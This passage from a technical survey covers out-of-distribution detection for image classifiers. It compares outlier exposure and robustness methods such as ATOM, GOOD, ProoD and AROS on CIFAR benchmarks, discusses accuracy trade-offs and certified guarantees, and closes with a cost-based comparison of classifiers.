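When YFCC15M replaced the 300,000 images as the outliers for CIFAR-10, the average AUROC of MSP fell only from 98.57% to 97.53% on the usual OOD sets. On the open-set benchmarks, where the unknown classes usually resemble the known ones, it fell from 93.24% to 87.52%, below the 88.90% of ordinary training. Accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 with YFCC15M was 95.47%, the same as without outliers. These results fit the shared-weights argument that outliers resembling the training classes help near-OOD detection more but also interfere more with classification. However, a single pair of outlier sets is not enough to establish it.

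Wang and colleagues also observed that as ID accuracy rises, detection improves on small datasets and worsens on large ones. They compared only a few training methods, including OE and a method from open-set recognition. With so few methods, the trend depends mostly on what each one does to the network, so it is weaker evidence about accuracy itself than the correlations across ordinary classifiers.

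### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Wan and colleagues compared the methods under one protocol, using a ResNet-18, the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5, and several runs for each result. They trained the CIFAR networks with outliers from Tiny ImageNet classes. The third dataset, ImageNet-200, has 200 ImageNet classes, and the other 800 served as outliers.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
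|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.06% | 88.03% | 90.73% |
| | OE | 94.63% | 94.82% | 96.00% |
| | Extra class | 93.83% | 94.84% | 96.71% |
| | AOE | 94.79% | 95.64% | 97.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 77.25% | 80.27% | 77.76% |
| | OE | 76.84% | 88.30% | 81.41% |
| | Extra class | 75.96% | 88.91% | 83.67% |
| | AOE | 76.90% | 88.32% | 86.04% |
| ImageNet-200 | Ordinary | 86.37% | 83.34% | 90.13% |
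| | OE | 85.78% | 84.51% | 88.21% |
| | Extra class | 86.27% | 84.21% | 89.78% |
| | AOE | 86.49% | 85.57% | 89.24% |

OE lowers accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.4 to 0.6 points. The drop on ImageNet-200 is several times the variation between runs, while the drops on the CIFAR datasets are about as large as that variation. Adding an extra class for outliers lowers accuracy by over a point on the CIFAR datasets but did not lower it in the OpenImages experiments, so the drop does not depend on the loss function alone. Detection again depends on how closely the training outliers match the test outliers. One of the two near-OOD sets for CIFAR comes from Tiny ImageNet, like the training outliers, and near-OOD AUROC rises by seven or eight points. On ImageNet-200, where the training outliers are other everyday categories, OE improves near-OOD detection but worsens far-OOD detection. Methods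 that perturb the outliers to make them harder can lower accuracy more, in one case by 6.5 points on ImageNet-200.

An outlier can resemble a training class, as a school bus resembles a truck, but a uniform target trains the network to give every class the same probability. AOE, the method that Wan and colleagues propose, instead takes the network's own prediction for the outlier and softens it by dividing the logits by a learned temperature $T>1$. With three classes and logits of 0 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 3 for "truck", the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.84. The uniform target is 0.33 and the softened one with $T=2$ is 0.63, so the push on the truck logit, which is the gap between prediction and target, falls from 0.51 to 0.22. This should disturb the features of real trucks less. On ImageNet-200, AOE is 0.7 points more accurate than OE and about as accurate as ordinary training.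 On the CIFAR datasets, AOE and OE differ in accuracy by no more than the variation between runs, but AOE detects outliers better. Random soft labels gave part of that benefit on CIFAR-100, raising far-OOD AUROC from 81.41% to 84.11%, so the resemblance between classes explains only some of it.

Blending is another way to get more informative outliers. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes MixOE, which trains on weighted averages of ID images and outliers. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, MixOE lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 94.55% and raised near-OOD AUROC only to 88.73%. *BootOOD* (2025) uses no real outliers and instead makes artificial ones from the features of ID images. The paper argues that accommodating a wide variety of outliers within the main classifier can reduce accuracy, and that even a carefully chosen set may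 miss the fine distinctions of near-OOD data.

Other changes to training can reduce accuracy more than OE itself does. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies networks that combine weights saved at different points in training. On CIFAR-100 with OE, this averaging gave 69.94% accuracy, compared with 73.94% for ordinary fine-tuning. A small correction to the weights raised the averaged network's accuracy to 72.69% and its energy-score AUROC on house numbers from 85.4% to 90.1%, so refining the method improved both accuracy and detection, as it did with OECC.

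Whether a change counts as a trade-off can depend on how detection is measured. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (November 2026) compared OE with a new variant, RecOE, on 100 ImageNet classes, using 800 others as outliers. RecOE raised accuracy from 77.26% to 78.90% and lowered FPR95 from 69.17% to 63.57%, but AUROC fell from 85.78% to 80.78%, so RecOE must do worse than OE at some other thresholds. Its accuracy gain therefore comes with worse detection when judged by AUROC, but not when judged by FPR95.

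## Can a classifier resist perturbed outliers without losing accuracy?

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a network to be unsure about OOD images, but small changes to such an image can make the network confident again. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with OE by adjusting each OOD image to raise its score, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range, which is hard to see. FPR95 rose from 3.66% to 99.94%, and AUROC fell from 98.82% to 0.34%, so a perturbed OOD image almost always scored as more ID-like than a real ID image.

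Several groups have trained classifiers to resist perturbed outliers. Some lose several points of accuracy and others lose almost none. The loss depends mostly on which images the training perturbs and on whether the same network has to both classify images and resist the perturbed outliers.

### Why outlier exposure fails under small changes

OE's loss depends on the network's output at each training outlier, but not at the images around it. In a small enough region a ReLU network is affine, so changing an outlier by $\delta$ changes the gap between two logits by $v\cdot\delta$, where $v$ is the gradient of the gap. Suppose that no pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by more than a radius $\epsilon$. An attacker gets the largest increase by moving every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps, which widens the gap by

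$$\epsilon\sum_i |v_i|$$

A CIFAR image has 3,072 values. If a two-class network assigns an outlier a probability of 50% for each class, and every $|v_i|$ is 0.1, an attacker with $\epsilon=0.01$ can widen the gap from 0 to 3.07, which raises the confidence to 95.6%. If random noise moves each value up or down by the same 0.01, the changes mostly cancel, so the gap typically changes by about 0.055 and the confidence rises to no more than about 51%. A network can therefore have low confidence on an outlier and almost all noisy copies of it, yet very high confidence on a few nearby images that random noise would almost never produce.

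Because the gradient changes with the input, a real attack takes many small steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, moves the pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient's sign, returns any out-of-range value to the allowed range, and recomputes the gradient.

### Adversarial and guaranteed AUROC

To measure resistance to such attacks, researchers compare each ID image with the most ID-like version of each OOD image within the radius:

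$$P\Big(S(x_{\text{ID}})>\max_{\lVert z-x_{\text{OOD}}\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}S(z)\Big)$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change in any pixel value. Nobody can compute this worst-case AUROC exactly for a network of useful size, but it can be bounded from both sides. An attack finds a high-scoring version of each OOD image, though perhaps not the highest-scoring one, so the resulting adversarial AUROC is an upper bound on the worst case. A proven upper bound on the score over the whole region gives a lower bound on the worst case, called the guaranteed AUROC.

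In the earlier example, four ID inputs had confidences 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and the AUROC was 75%. Suppose an attack raises the four OOD confidences to 0.98, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.65. Nine of the 16 pairs are still in the right order, so the adversarial AUROC is 56%. If we can also prove that the four OOD confidences never exceed 0.985, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.85, at least seven pairs stay in the right order, and the guaranteed AUROC is 44%. The worst-case AUROC lies between 44% and 56%.

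A score that ignored the image would keep an AUROC of 50% under any perturbation, so a detector is useful only if it also does well on unperturbed images.

### Training on perturbed outliers

In the work that proved ReLU networks overconfident far from their training data, Hein and colleagues also proposed ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training). It applies the outlier loss to the worst image near each outlier instead of to the outlier itself. In the version that Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, used, the loss is

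$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-\tilde x\rVert\le\epsilon}-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\log p_k(z)\Big]$$

Without the maximum, this is the OE loss. PGD searches for the perturbation that makes the network most confident, and training then updates the weights to lower the confidence on that perturbed input. Each search takes several passes through the network, so training takes much more compute than ordinary OE.

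ATOM (adversarial training with informative outlier mining) puts outliers in an extra class, $K+1$, and replaces the bracketed term with

$$\max_{\lVert z-\tilde x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}-\log p_{K+1}(z)$$

The method perturbs half of the outliers in each batch and leaves the other half unchanged. The system labels an accepted image with the most probable of the $K$ ordinary classes.

ATOM also chooses its outliers, because a random web photograph is usually so unlike the training classes that the network rejects it easily and learns little from it. Before each pass through the training data, ATOM draws 400,000 outliers and ranks them by the probability the network currently gives them of belonging to the outlier class, from lowest to highest. It skips the first fraction $q$ of the list and trains on the next 100,000. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues set $q$ to 0.125, which skips the 50,000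 outliers that look most like training images. The outlier collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, contains near-duplicates of CIFAR photographs, and training on those as outliers would harm the network. With a set of ImageNet photographs that contained far fewer near-duplicates, skipping none worked best.

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues tested the two parts of ATOM separately, averaging over six OOD test sets:

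| Training | AUROC, unperturbed | AUROC, perturbed | FPR95, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining without perturbation | 99.28% | 1.22% | 99.90% |
| Perturbation without mining | 99.11% | 68.64% | 44.31% |
| ATOM | 99.20% | 88.94% | 20.55% |

ATOM did not seem to reduce accuracy. Its networks reached 95.20% on CIFAR-10 and 75.06% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.39% and 75.05% for ordinary training. ACET reached 91.48% and 74.43%.

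### Stronger attacks on the same models

These results depended on the strength of the attack. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked the released ACET and ATOM networks again. Their attack searched more thoroughly, but allowed changes of only 0.01, about a third of the 8/255 covered in training.

| Released network | Accuracy | Adversarial AUROC, other CIFAR dataset | Adversarial AUROC, house numbers |
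|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ATOM | 95.20% | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ACET | 91.48% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ATOM | 75.06% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ACET | 74.43% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Three of the four networks had almost no resistance to the attack. The exception, the CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET, was also the only one clearly less accurate than a network trained in the ordinary way. The training therefore appeared to preserve accuracy partly because most of the networks had not become robust.

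Weak attacks fail on these networks because training makes the output flat around outliers. Where the output is flat, the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move, even if a confident region is nearby. Meinke and colleagues therefore started PGD from several places, including random points within the radius and a lower-contrast version of the image, and added an attack that needs no gradients. Even so, an adversarial AUROC is measured only on the perturbations the attacks found, so a better attack could lower it.

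### Perturbing ID images as well

Training on perturbed outliers does not directly require the network to give a perturbed cat photograph the same label as the original. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) added this requirement in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*. Their method, ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure), applies the worst-case loss to both ID images and outliers, because an attacker might also want a detector to reject a genuine ID image, such as a stop sign.

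Training on perturbed images can lower accuracy substantially, even with a radius of only 1/255. ALOE reached 93.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.08% for ordinary training, but only 71.62% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.26%. Perturbing ID images without outliers gave even lower accuracies, 92.97% and 70.58%, so the perturbed ID images explain the loss better than the outliers do. These are single runs, and the small difference on CIFAR-10 could be chance. When an attacker perturbed both ID and OOD images, the CIFAR-100 network's average AUROC was 61.20% with ALOE, compared with 2.94% with OE.

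A simplified example shows why training on perturbed ID images reduces accuracy more than training on perturbed outliers. Suppose a faint pattern is 0.005 brighter in photographs of cats and 0.005 darker in photographs of dogs. An ordinary network can use this pattern to tell them apart. But a perturbation of 0.01 turns the cat version into the dog version, so a network trained on perturbed ID images has to ignore the pattern and may make more mistakes on unperturbed images. A network trained on perturbed outliers only has to keep the pattern from making it confident when an image shows neither animal. It can still use the pattern to tell cats from dogs, although it may be difficult to learn to use the pattern in one case and not the other.

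Augustin and colleagues compared the choices more directly while developing RATIO. This method also perturbs both ID images and outliers, but it limits the total length of the change, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The limit was 1 for outliers and either 0.25 or 0.5 for ID images. The AUROCs were measured under attack and averaged over several OOD sets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 adversarial AUROC | House-number accuracy | House-number adversarial AUROC |
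|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 1.6% | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| OE | 96.4% | 8.7% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 81.9% | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| ID images perturbed by 0.25 | 94.0% | 42.0% | 96.7% | 48.3% |
| ID images perturbed by 0.5 | 90.8% | 57.4% | 94.4% | 51.1% |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5% | 84.3% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1% | 83.6% | 94.3% | 97.5% |

On house numbers, perturbing only the outliers made the network highly resistant to perturbed outliers without lowering accuracy. Perturbing ID images by 0.5 lowered accuracy by about three points, with or without outliers in training. On CIFAR-10, ACET was two points less accurate than ordinary training, but it used a ResNet-18 because the larger ResNet-50 did not train successfully with ACET. On CIFAR-100, ACET failed even with the ResNet-18. RATIO trained successfully there, but its accuracy was 74.4% with the smaller ID radius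 and 69.2% with the larger, compared with 81.5% for ordinary training.

RATIO gives up this accuracy but makes the network more robust to perturbed ID images. Its CIFAR-10 network with the smaller radius labelled 70.5% of ID images correctly when an attacker perturbed them by up to 0.5, while the ordinary network labelled none correctly. ACET's network labelled 52.3% correctly, although its training had not perturbed any ID images. Learning to ignore misleading patterns in outliers evidently helps with perturbed ID images too. A team worried only about OOD inputs has less reason to give up accuracy for the additional protection of RATIO or ALOE.

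### Guarantees from interval bounds

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) obtained guaranteed AUROCs well above zero with GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), a method that uses interval bounds instead of PGD.

Interval bounds replace each number in the network with a range that must contain it. At the input, the range of a pixel is $[x_i-\epsilon,\,x_i+\epsilon]$. For a unit with weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, the upper limit before the ReLU is

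$$\sum_{w_i>0}w_i\,\overline{x}_i+\sum_{w_i<0}w_i\,\underline{x}_i+b$$

where $\overline x_i$ and $\underline x_i$ are the upper and lower limits of its inputs. Swapping these limits gives the lower limit of the unit. The ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both limits gives a valid range for the next layer.

In the last layer, the same calculation gives an upper limit $u_{kl}$ for each logit difference $z_k-z_l$. The confidence then obeys

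$$\max_k p_k\le\max_k\frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or 23.2%. GOOD trains the network to make the limits on these differences small in a region around each outlier, so the confidence has to stay low throughout that region.

The bounds are always correct but can be too wide. Suppose two hidden units both copy a pixel whose range is 0.4 to 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval bounds give a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because they are calculated as if the two copies could vary independently. This extra width builds up from layer to layer, so Bitterwolf and colleagues used shallower networks than the ResNets usually used for CIFAR-10.

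An outlier that resembles a training class causes another problem. If 80 Million Tiny Images contains a photograph of a truck, GOOD has to lower the confidence of everything close to it, including real trucks. The quantile version of GOOD therefore ranks the outliers in each batch by their worst-case loss and applies that loss only to the easiest ones. GOOD80 does this for 80% of outliers and uses their unperturbed versions for the rest, while GOOD100 applies the worst-case loss to all of them. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and a radius of 0.01, the results were:

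| Training | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| OE | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD40 | 89.5% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD90 | 90.2% | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Raising the quantile from GOOD80 to GOOD100 lowers clean AUROC, measured on unperturbed images, from 85.6% to 70.0% and raises guaranteed AUROC from 42.3% to 54.2%, while accuracy stays near 90%. The trade-off is therefore between clean and guaranteed detection rather than between accuracy and detection. The lower accuracy comes from the network architecture, since even ordinary training reaches only 90.1% on it, about five points less than on a ResNet-18.

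House numbers look so different from the outliers that even the trade-off between clean and guaranteed detection nearly disappears. GOOD100 reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training. Against CIFAR-100, its clean AUROC was 99.0%, and its guaranteed AUROC was 97.3% at the larger radius of 0.03. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 85.2% for a house-number classifier trained with interval bounds around the ID images at a radius of 0.01. As with PGD, protecting the region around ID images reduces accuracy far more than protecting the region around outliers.

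### A separate detector

Deep networks classify well but have loose interval bounds, so Meinke and colleagues gave the two tasks to two networks. In their method, ProoD, a small discriminator estimates the probability $r(x)$ that an image is ID, and an ordinary deep classifier estimates class probabilities $p(y\mid x,\text{ID})$. ProoD combines them as

$$p(y\mid x)=r(x)\,p(y\mid x,\text{ID})+\frac{1-r(x)}{K}$$

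This has the same form as the output of an ideal OE classifier, but $r(x)$ now comes from a separate network. Because no class probability exceeds 1,

$$p(y\mid x)\le r(x)+\frac{1-r(x)}{K}=\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\,r(x)$$

Interval bounds give an upper limit on $r$ for every input within the radius. If that limit is 0.3 and there are ten classes, the final confidence is at most $0.1+0.9\times0.3=0.37$, even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier, which can have any architecture.

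Mixing a classifier's prediction with a uniform distribution leaves the predicted label unchanged, as in the ideal OE classifier. Meinke and colleagues tested this with an existing OE network and a separately trained discriminator. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 94.91%, while guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose from 0% to 44.7%. This is direct evidence that a classifier can gain a guarantee for perturbed outliers without losing accuracy.

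The discriminator has five layers and a single output $g(x)$, with $r(x)=1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$. Its training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log(1+e^{-g(x)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\log(1+e^{\bar g(\tilde x)})\big]$$

where $\bar g$ is the upper interval bound around an outlier. Each outlier needs only this one bound, instead of GOOD's limits for every pair of classes, which makes training more stable and allows more classes. In the full version of ProoD, Meinke and colleagues then fix the discriminator and train the classifier with OE on the combined output.

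The discriminator alone is weak, with a clean AUROC of only 62.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The combination works because the two networks fail on different inputs. Suppose an unperturbed outlier has $r=0.8$ but a classifier confidence of only 0.15, which gives a final confidence of 0.14. If an attack raises the classifier's confidence to 1 but can raise $r$ only to 0.85, the final confidence is 0.865. An ID image with a classifier confidence of 0.99 still ranks above this outlier if its $r$ is 0.95 (final confidence 0.946), but not if its $r$ is 0.7 (0.723). The guarantee therefore keeps only some ID images ranked above the attacked outlier.

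### Choosing how much to guarantee

The discriminator's loss weights ID images and perturbed outliers equally, as if half of all inputs were attacks. This makes $r$ low even for many ID images, which can harm clean detection. ProoD therefore adds a constant $\Delta$ to $g$ after training the discriminator, which multiplies the odds $r/(1-r)$ by $e^{\Delta}$. Setting $\Delta = 3$ amounts to assuming that ID inputs are about 20 times as common as OOD ones. In the example, this raises the limit on $r$ from 0.3 to 0.896, so the limit on confidence rises from 0.37 to 0.91.

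Meinke and colleagues tried shifts $\Delta$ from 0 to 6. Among those with a higher clean AUROC than OE on the type of outlier used in training, they picked the one with the highest guaranteed AUROC. They did not learn $\Delta$ during training, because the loss on ID images would push it upwards until the guarantee disappeared. As in GOOD, the setting mainly trades clean detection for guaranteed detection.

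### The methods on the same data

Meinke and colleagues retrained the main methods with photographs from OpenImages as outliers and a radius of 0.01. The two tables show results on one near-OOD and one far-OOD test set for each CIFAR dataset. Each cell lists clean, adversarial and guaranteed AUROC in that order.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 as OOD | House numbers as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
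| Ordinary | 95.01% | 90.0 / below 1 / 0 | 93.8 / 0.3 / 0 |
| OE | 94.91% | 91.1 / below 1 / 0 | 97.3 / 0.0 / 0 |
| ATOM | 93.63% | 78.3 / 21.7 / 0 | 94.4 / 24.1 / 0 |
| ACET | 93.43% | 86.0 / 4.0 / 0 | 99.3 / 4.6 / 0 |
| GOOD80 | 87.39% | 76.7 / 57.1 / 47.1 | 90.8 / 76.8 / 43.4 |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 89.8 / 46.8 / 46.1 | 98.3 / 54.1 / 53.3 |

| CIFAR-100 classifier | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 as OOD | House numbers as OOD |
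|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.38% | 77.7 / 0.4 / 0 | 81.9 / 0.2 / 0 |
| OE | 77.25% | 77.4 / 0.2 / 0 | 92.3 / 0.0 / 0 |
| ATOM | 68.32% | 78.3 / 50.3 / 0 | 91.1 / 67.0 / 0 |
| ACET | 73.02% | 73.0 / 1.4 / 0 | 97.8 / 0.7 / 0 |
| ProoD | 77.16% | 76.6 / 17.4 / 17.3 | 91.5 / 19.8 / 19.7 |

ProoD makes two more mistakes than the ordinary classifier on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 22 more on CIFAR-100. Its clean AUROC is within about a point of OE's or better. ACET makes 158 more mistakes than the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and 436 more on CIFAR-100, yet it barely resists the attack. ACET did succeed on the shallow network in the GOOD experiments, which fits the observation by Meinke and colleagues that ACET and ATOM only sometimes become robust.

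The tables also show that giving up accuracy can still improve resistance to perturbed outliers. On CIFAR-100, ATOM's adversarial AUROC is far higher than ProoD's, but its accuracy is nine points below that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, GOOD80 resists the attacks better than ProoD, but its accuracy is 7.6 points lower. GOOD could not be trained usefully on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy stayed below 25%.

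ProoD's guarantee is modest, since its guaranteed AUROC of 46.1% is below the 50% of a detector that ignores the image. But an attacker cannot push ProoD's AUROC to zero, as one can with OE, and its clean AUROC stays near 90%. Stronger attacks would not lower ProoD's adversarial AUROC much, because it is at most 1.4 points above the guaranteed AUROC on every test set in the main comparison.

ProoD also worked on larger photographs. On a simplified version of ImageNet with nine kinds of animal, its accuracy was 97.25%, compared with 97.10% for OE and 96.34% for ordinary training. With photographs of flowers as OOD data, its clean AUROC was 96.9%, the same as for OE, and its guaranteed AUROC was 57.5%. Nine broad classes are much easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000, so these results do not show how ProoD would perform on all 1,000 classes.

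### Inputs far from the data

ProoD also prevents the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their training data. Its discriminator has only negative weights in the last layer, and the ReLU units that feed that layer cannot be negative. Its output is therefore

$$g(x)=b-\sum_j |w_j|\,h_j(x),\qquad h_j(x)\ge 0$$

Far enough along a ray from the origin, each $h_j$ either grows in proportion to the distance or stays constant. If at least one grows, $g$ falls without limit, $r$ tends to 0 and the confidence tends to $1/K$. Meinke and colleagues could not prove that at least one $h_j$ always grows, but one did in every case they checked, including 100 directions they had optimised to keep $r$ high.

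An earlier method, CCU (certified certain uncertainty), gives a similar guarantee by combining a classifier with simple estimates of the ID and OOD densities. Those estimates work far from the data but are too crude to separate ID photographs from similar OOD ones. In the GOOD experiments, CCU reached 91.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than with ordinary training, but its guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-100 was zero.

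### What the guarantees leave out

A radius of 0.01 is only about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps. When Meinke and colleagues allowed changes of 8/255 without retraining, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC against near-OOD images fell from 46.1% to 39.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.3% to 13.7% on CIFAR-100. ATOM's adversarial AUROC fell from 21.7% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.3% to 10.4% on CIFAR-100. ProoD's guarantee extends to larger changes in individual pixel values, but it doesn't cover rotations, blur or other changes that alter many pixels by more than the radius.

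A more serious limitation is that ProoD gives almost no protection against a determined attacker at the customary threshold, which accepts 95% of ID images. At that threshold on CIFAR-10, ProoD wrongly accepts 48.0% of unperturbed CIFAR-100 images (its FPR95), slightly fewer than OE, but an attack raised this to 99.7%. A perturbed outlier only has to score higher than the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images to be accepted. The guaranteed AUROC comes largely from stricter thresholds, which would also reject many ID images.

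Giving up more accuracy can yield stronger empirical resistance. Meinke and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on perturbed ID images, with an accuracy of 87.35%. Its adversarial AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 75.3%, and adding ProoD's discriminator raised this to 75.6% without changing any predicted labels. The guaranteed AUROC was only 14.3%, so most of this resistance is unproven.

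Smoothing can give guarantees for deeper detectors. It averages a score over many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise, so no small change to the image can alter the average much. If a score between 0 and 1 has a smoothed value $s$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can raise it to at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s)+\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

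where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s=0.3$, $\sigma=0.25$ and $\epsilon=0.125$, the limit is 0.49. But $\epsilon$ here is the total length of the change. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 0.01 gives a length of 0.55, so a guarantee for 0.125 covers uniform changes of only about 0.002 per value.

Noise also makes images harder to classify. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, can clean each noisy copy before it enters the network. If only the detector uses the noisy copies, the classifier's labels and test error stay the same. Researchers are still developing smoothing methods for robust OOD detection, as in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026).

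### Attacks on both ID and OOD images

ProoD assumes that nobody perturbs ID images. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) instead allowed changes of 8/255 to both ID and OOD images. On CIFAR-10, almost all earlier defences then did worse than chance. A detector can fail this test even if its scores for OOD images hardly change, because the attacker can also lower the scores of ID images.

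Their own method, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), also separates detection from classification. It takes features from a classifier already trained on perturbed ID images and passes them to a discriminator, which learns to tell perturbed ID images from perturbed outliers. A generator adds artificial outliers as features, which are easier to produce than whole images. In a two-dimensional example, perturbing only the outliers tightened the accepted region around the ID data, while perturbing the ID data enlarged it. Improving resistance to one kind of attack can therefore weaken resistance to the other, even when class labels aren't used. ATD can also be hard to train. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points to convergence problems in ATD's generator-and-discriminator design and instead uses a form of adversarial training that avoids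 sharp minima of the loss.

Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, reported much better results with a method called AROS, which needs no outlier images. AROS first trains a classifier on perturbed ID images and fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. It then draws unlikely points from these distributions to serve as artificial outliers. The features $z$ next pass through a layer that lets them evolve over time according to

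$$\frac{dz}{dt}=f(z)$$

Training encourages ID and OOD features to settle at separate stable points, so that a slightly perturbed feature moves back towards its stable point. For example, if a feature follows $dz/dt=f(z)=-2(z-z^\ast)$, a displacement of 0.1 from the stable point $z^\ast$ shrinks to about 0.014 after one unit of time. A final layer with orthogonal weights keeps the ID and OOD points far apart.

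When both in-distribution and outlier images were attacked, AROS raised AUROC from the previous 37.8% to 80.1% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and from 29.0% to 67.0% with the datasets swapped. These AUROCs were measured under specific attacks and are not guaranteed, because stability theory describes what happens to features close to a stable point but does not show that every perturbed image within the radius has features that close. Mirzaei and Mathis used strong attacks, including 1,000 steps of PGD, but ATOM's history is a reason to treat such figures as upper bounds.

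Both ATD and AROS start from a classifier trained on perturbed ID images, the step that lowered accuracy most in the earlier experiments. If the same classifier also assigns the labels, the system has that classifier's higher test error. An engineer could instead take the labels from an ordinary network and use ATD or AROS only to detect OOD inputs. This would keep the ordinary network's test error on unperturbed images, but an attacker could still change the predicted labels of ID images that the detector accepts.

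## How should a more accurate classifier be compared with a better detector?

A change in training can raise accuracy but weaken OOD detection, or the reverse. Accuracy and AUROC are not enough to judge whether such a change is worthwhile, because neither depends on how many of a system's inputs are OOD or how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### A comparison with costs

Suppose classifier A has 80% accuracy and an FPR95 of 50%, and classifier B has 76% accuracy and an FPR95 of 42%. Both accept 95% of ID inputs. Assume for simplicity that each detector rejects misclassified ID inputs at the same rate as correctly classified ones. A then accepts and misclassifies $0.95\times 20\%=19.0\%$ of ID inputs, and B $0.95\times 24\%=22.8\%$.

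Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, and let accepting an OOD input cost $c$ times as much as accepting a mislabelled ID input. The average costs per input are

$$C_A=0.190\,(1-\pi)+0.50\,c\,\pi,\qquad C_B=0.228\,(1-\pi)+0.42\,c\,\pi$$

Both systems reject 5% of ID inputs, so the cost of those rejections is the same and drops out. B is cheaper when

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}>\frac{0.228-0.190}{c\,(0.50-0.42)}=\frac{0.475}{c}$$

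At equal costs, B wins once about 32% of inputs are OOD. If accepting an OOD input costs ten times as much, B wins from about 4.5%. For 10,000 inputs of which 10% are OOD, the totals are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled ID inputs accepted | 1,710 | 2,052 |
| OOD inputs accepted | 500 | 420 |
| Total cost with $c=1$ | 2,210 | 2,472 |
| Total cost with $c=10$ | 6,710 | 6,252 |

If OOD inputs are common or harmful when accepted, a team would choose a stricter threshold, and B's lower FPR95 does not guarantee that B is still better at that threshold. A fair comparison gives each classifier the threshold that minimises the total harm from its own errors.

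The assumption about rejections overstates the number of mislabelled inputs that are accepted, because many detectors reject mistakes more often than correct answers. If both detectors rejected only mistakes, A would accept and mislabel 15% of ID inputs and B 19%. The gap would grow only from 3.8 to 4.0 points, and B would be better above an OOD share of 33% at equal costs or 4.8% at $c=10$. The bias therefore nearly cancels in the comparison if the two detectors are equally good at finding mistakes.

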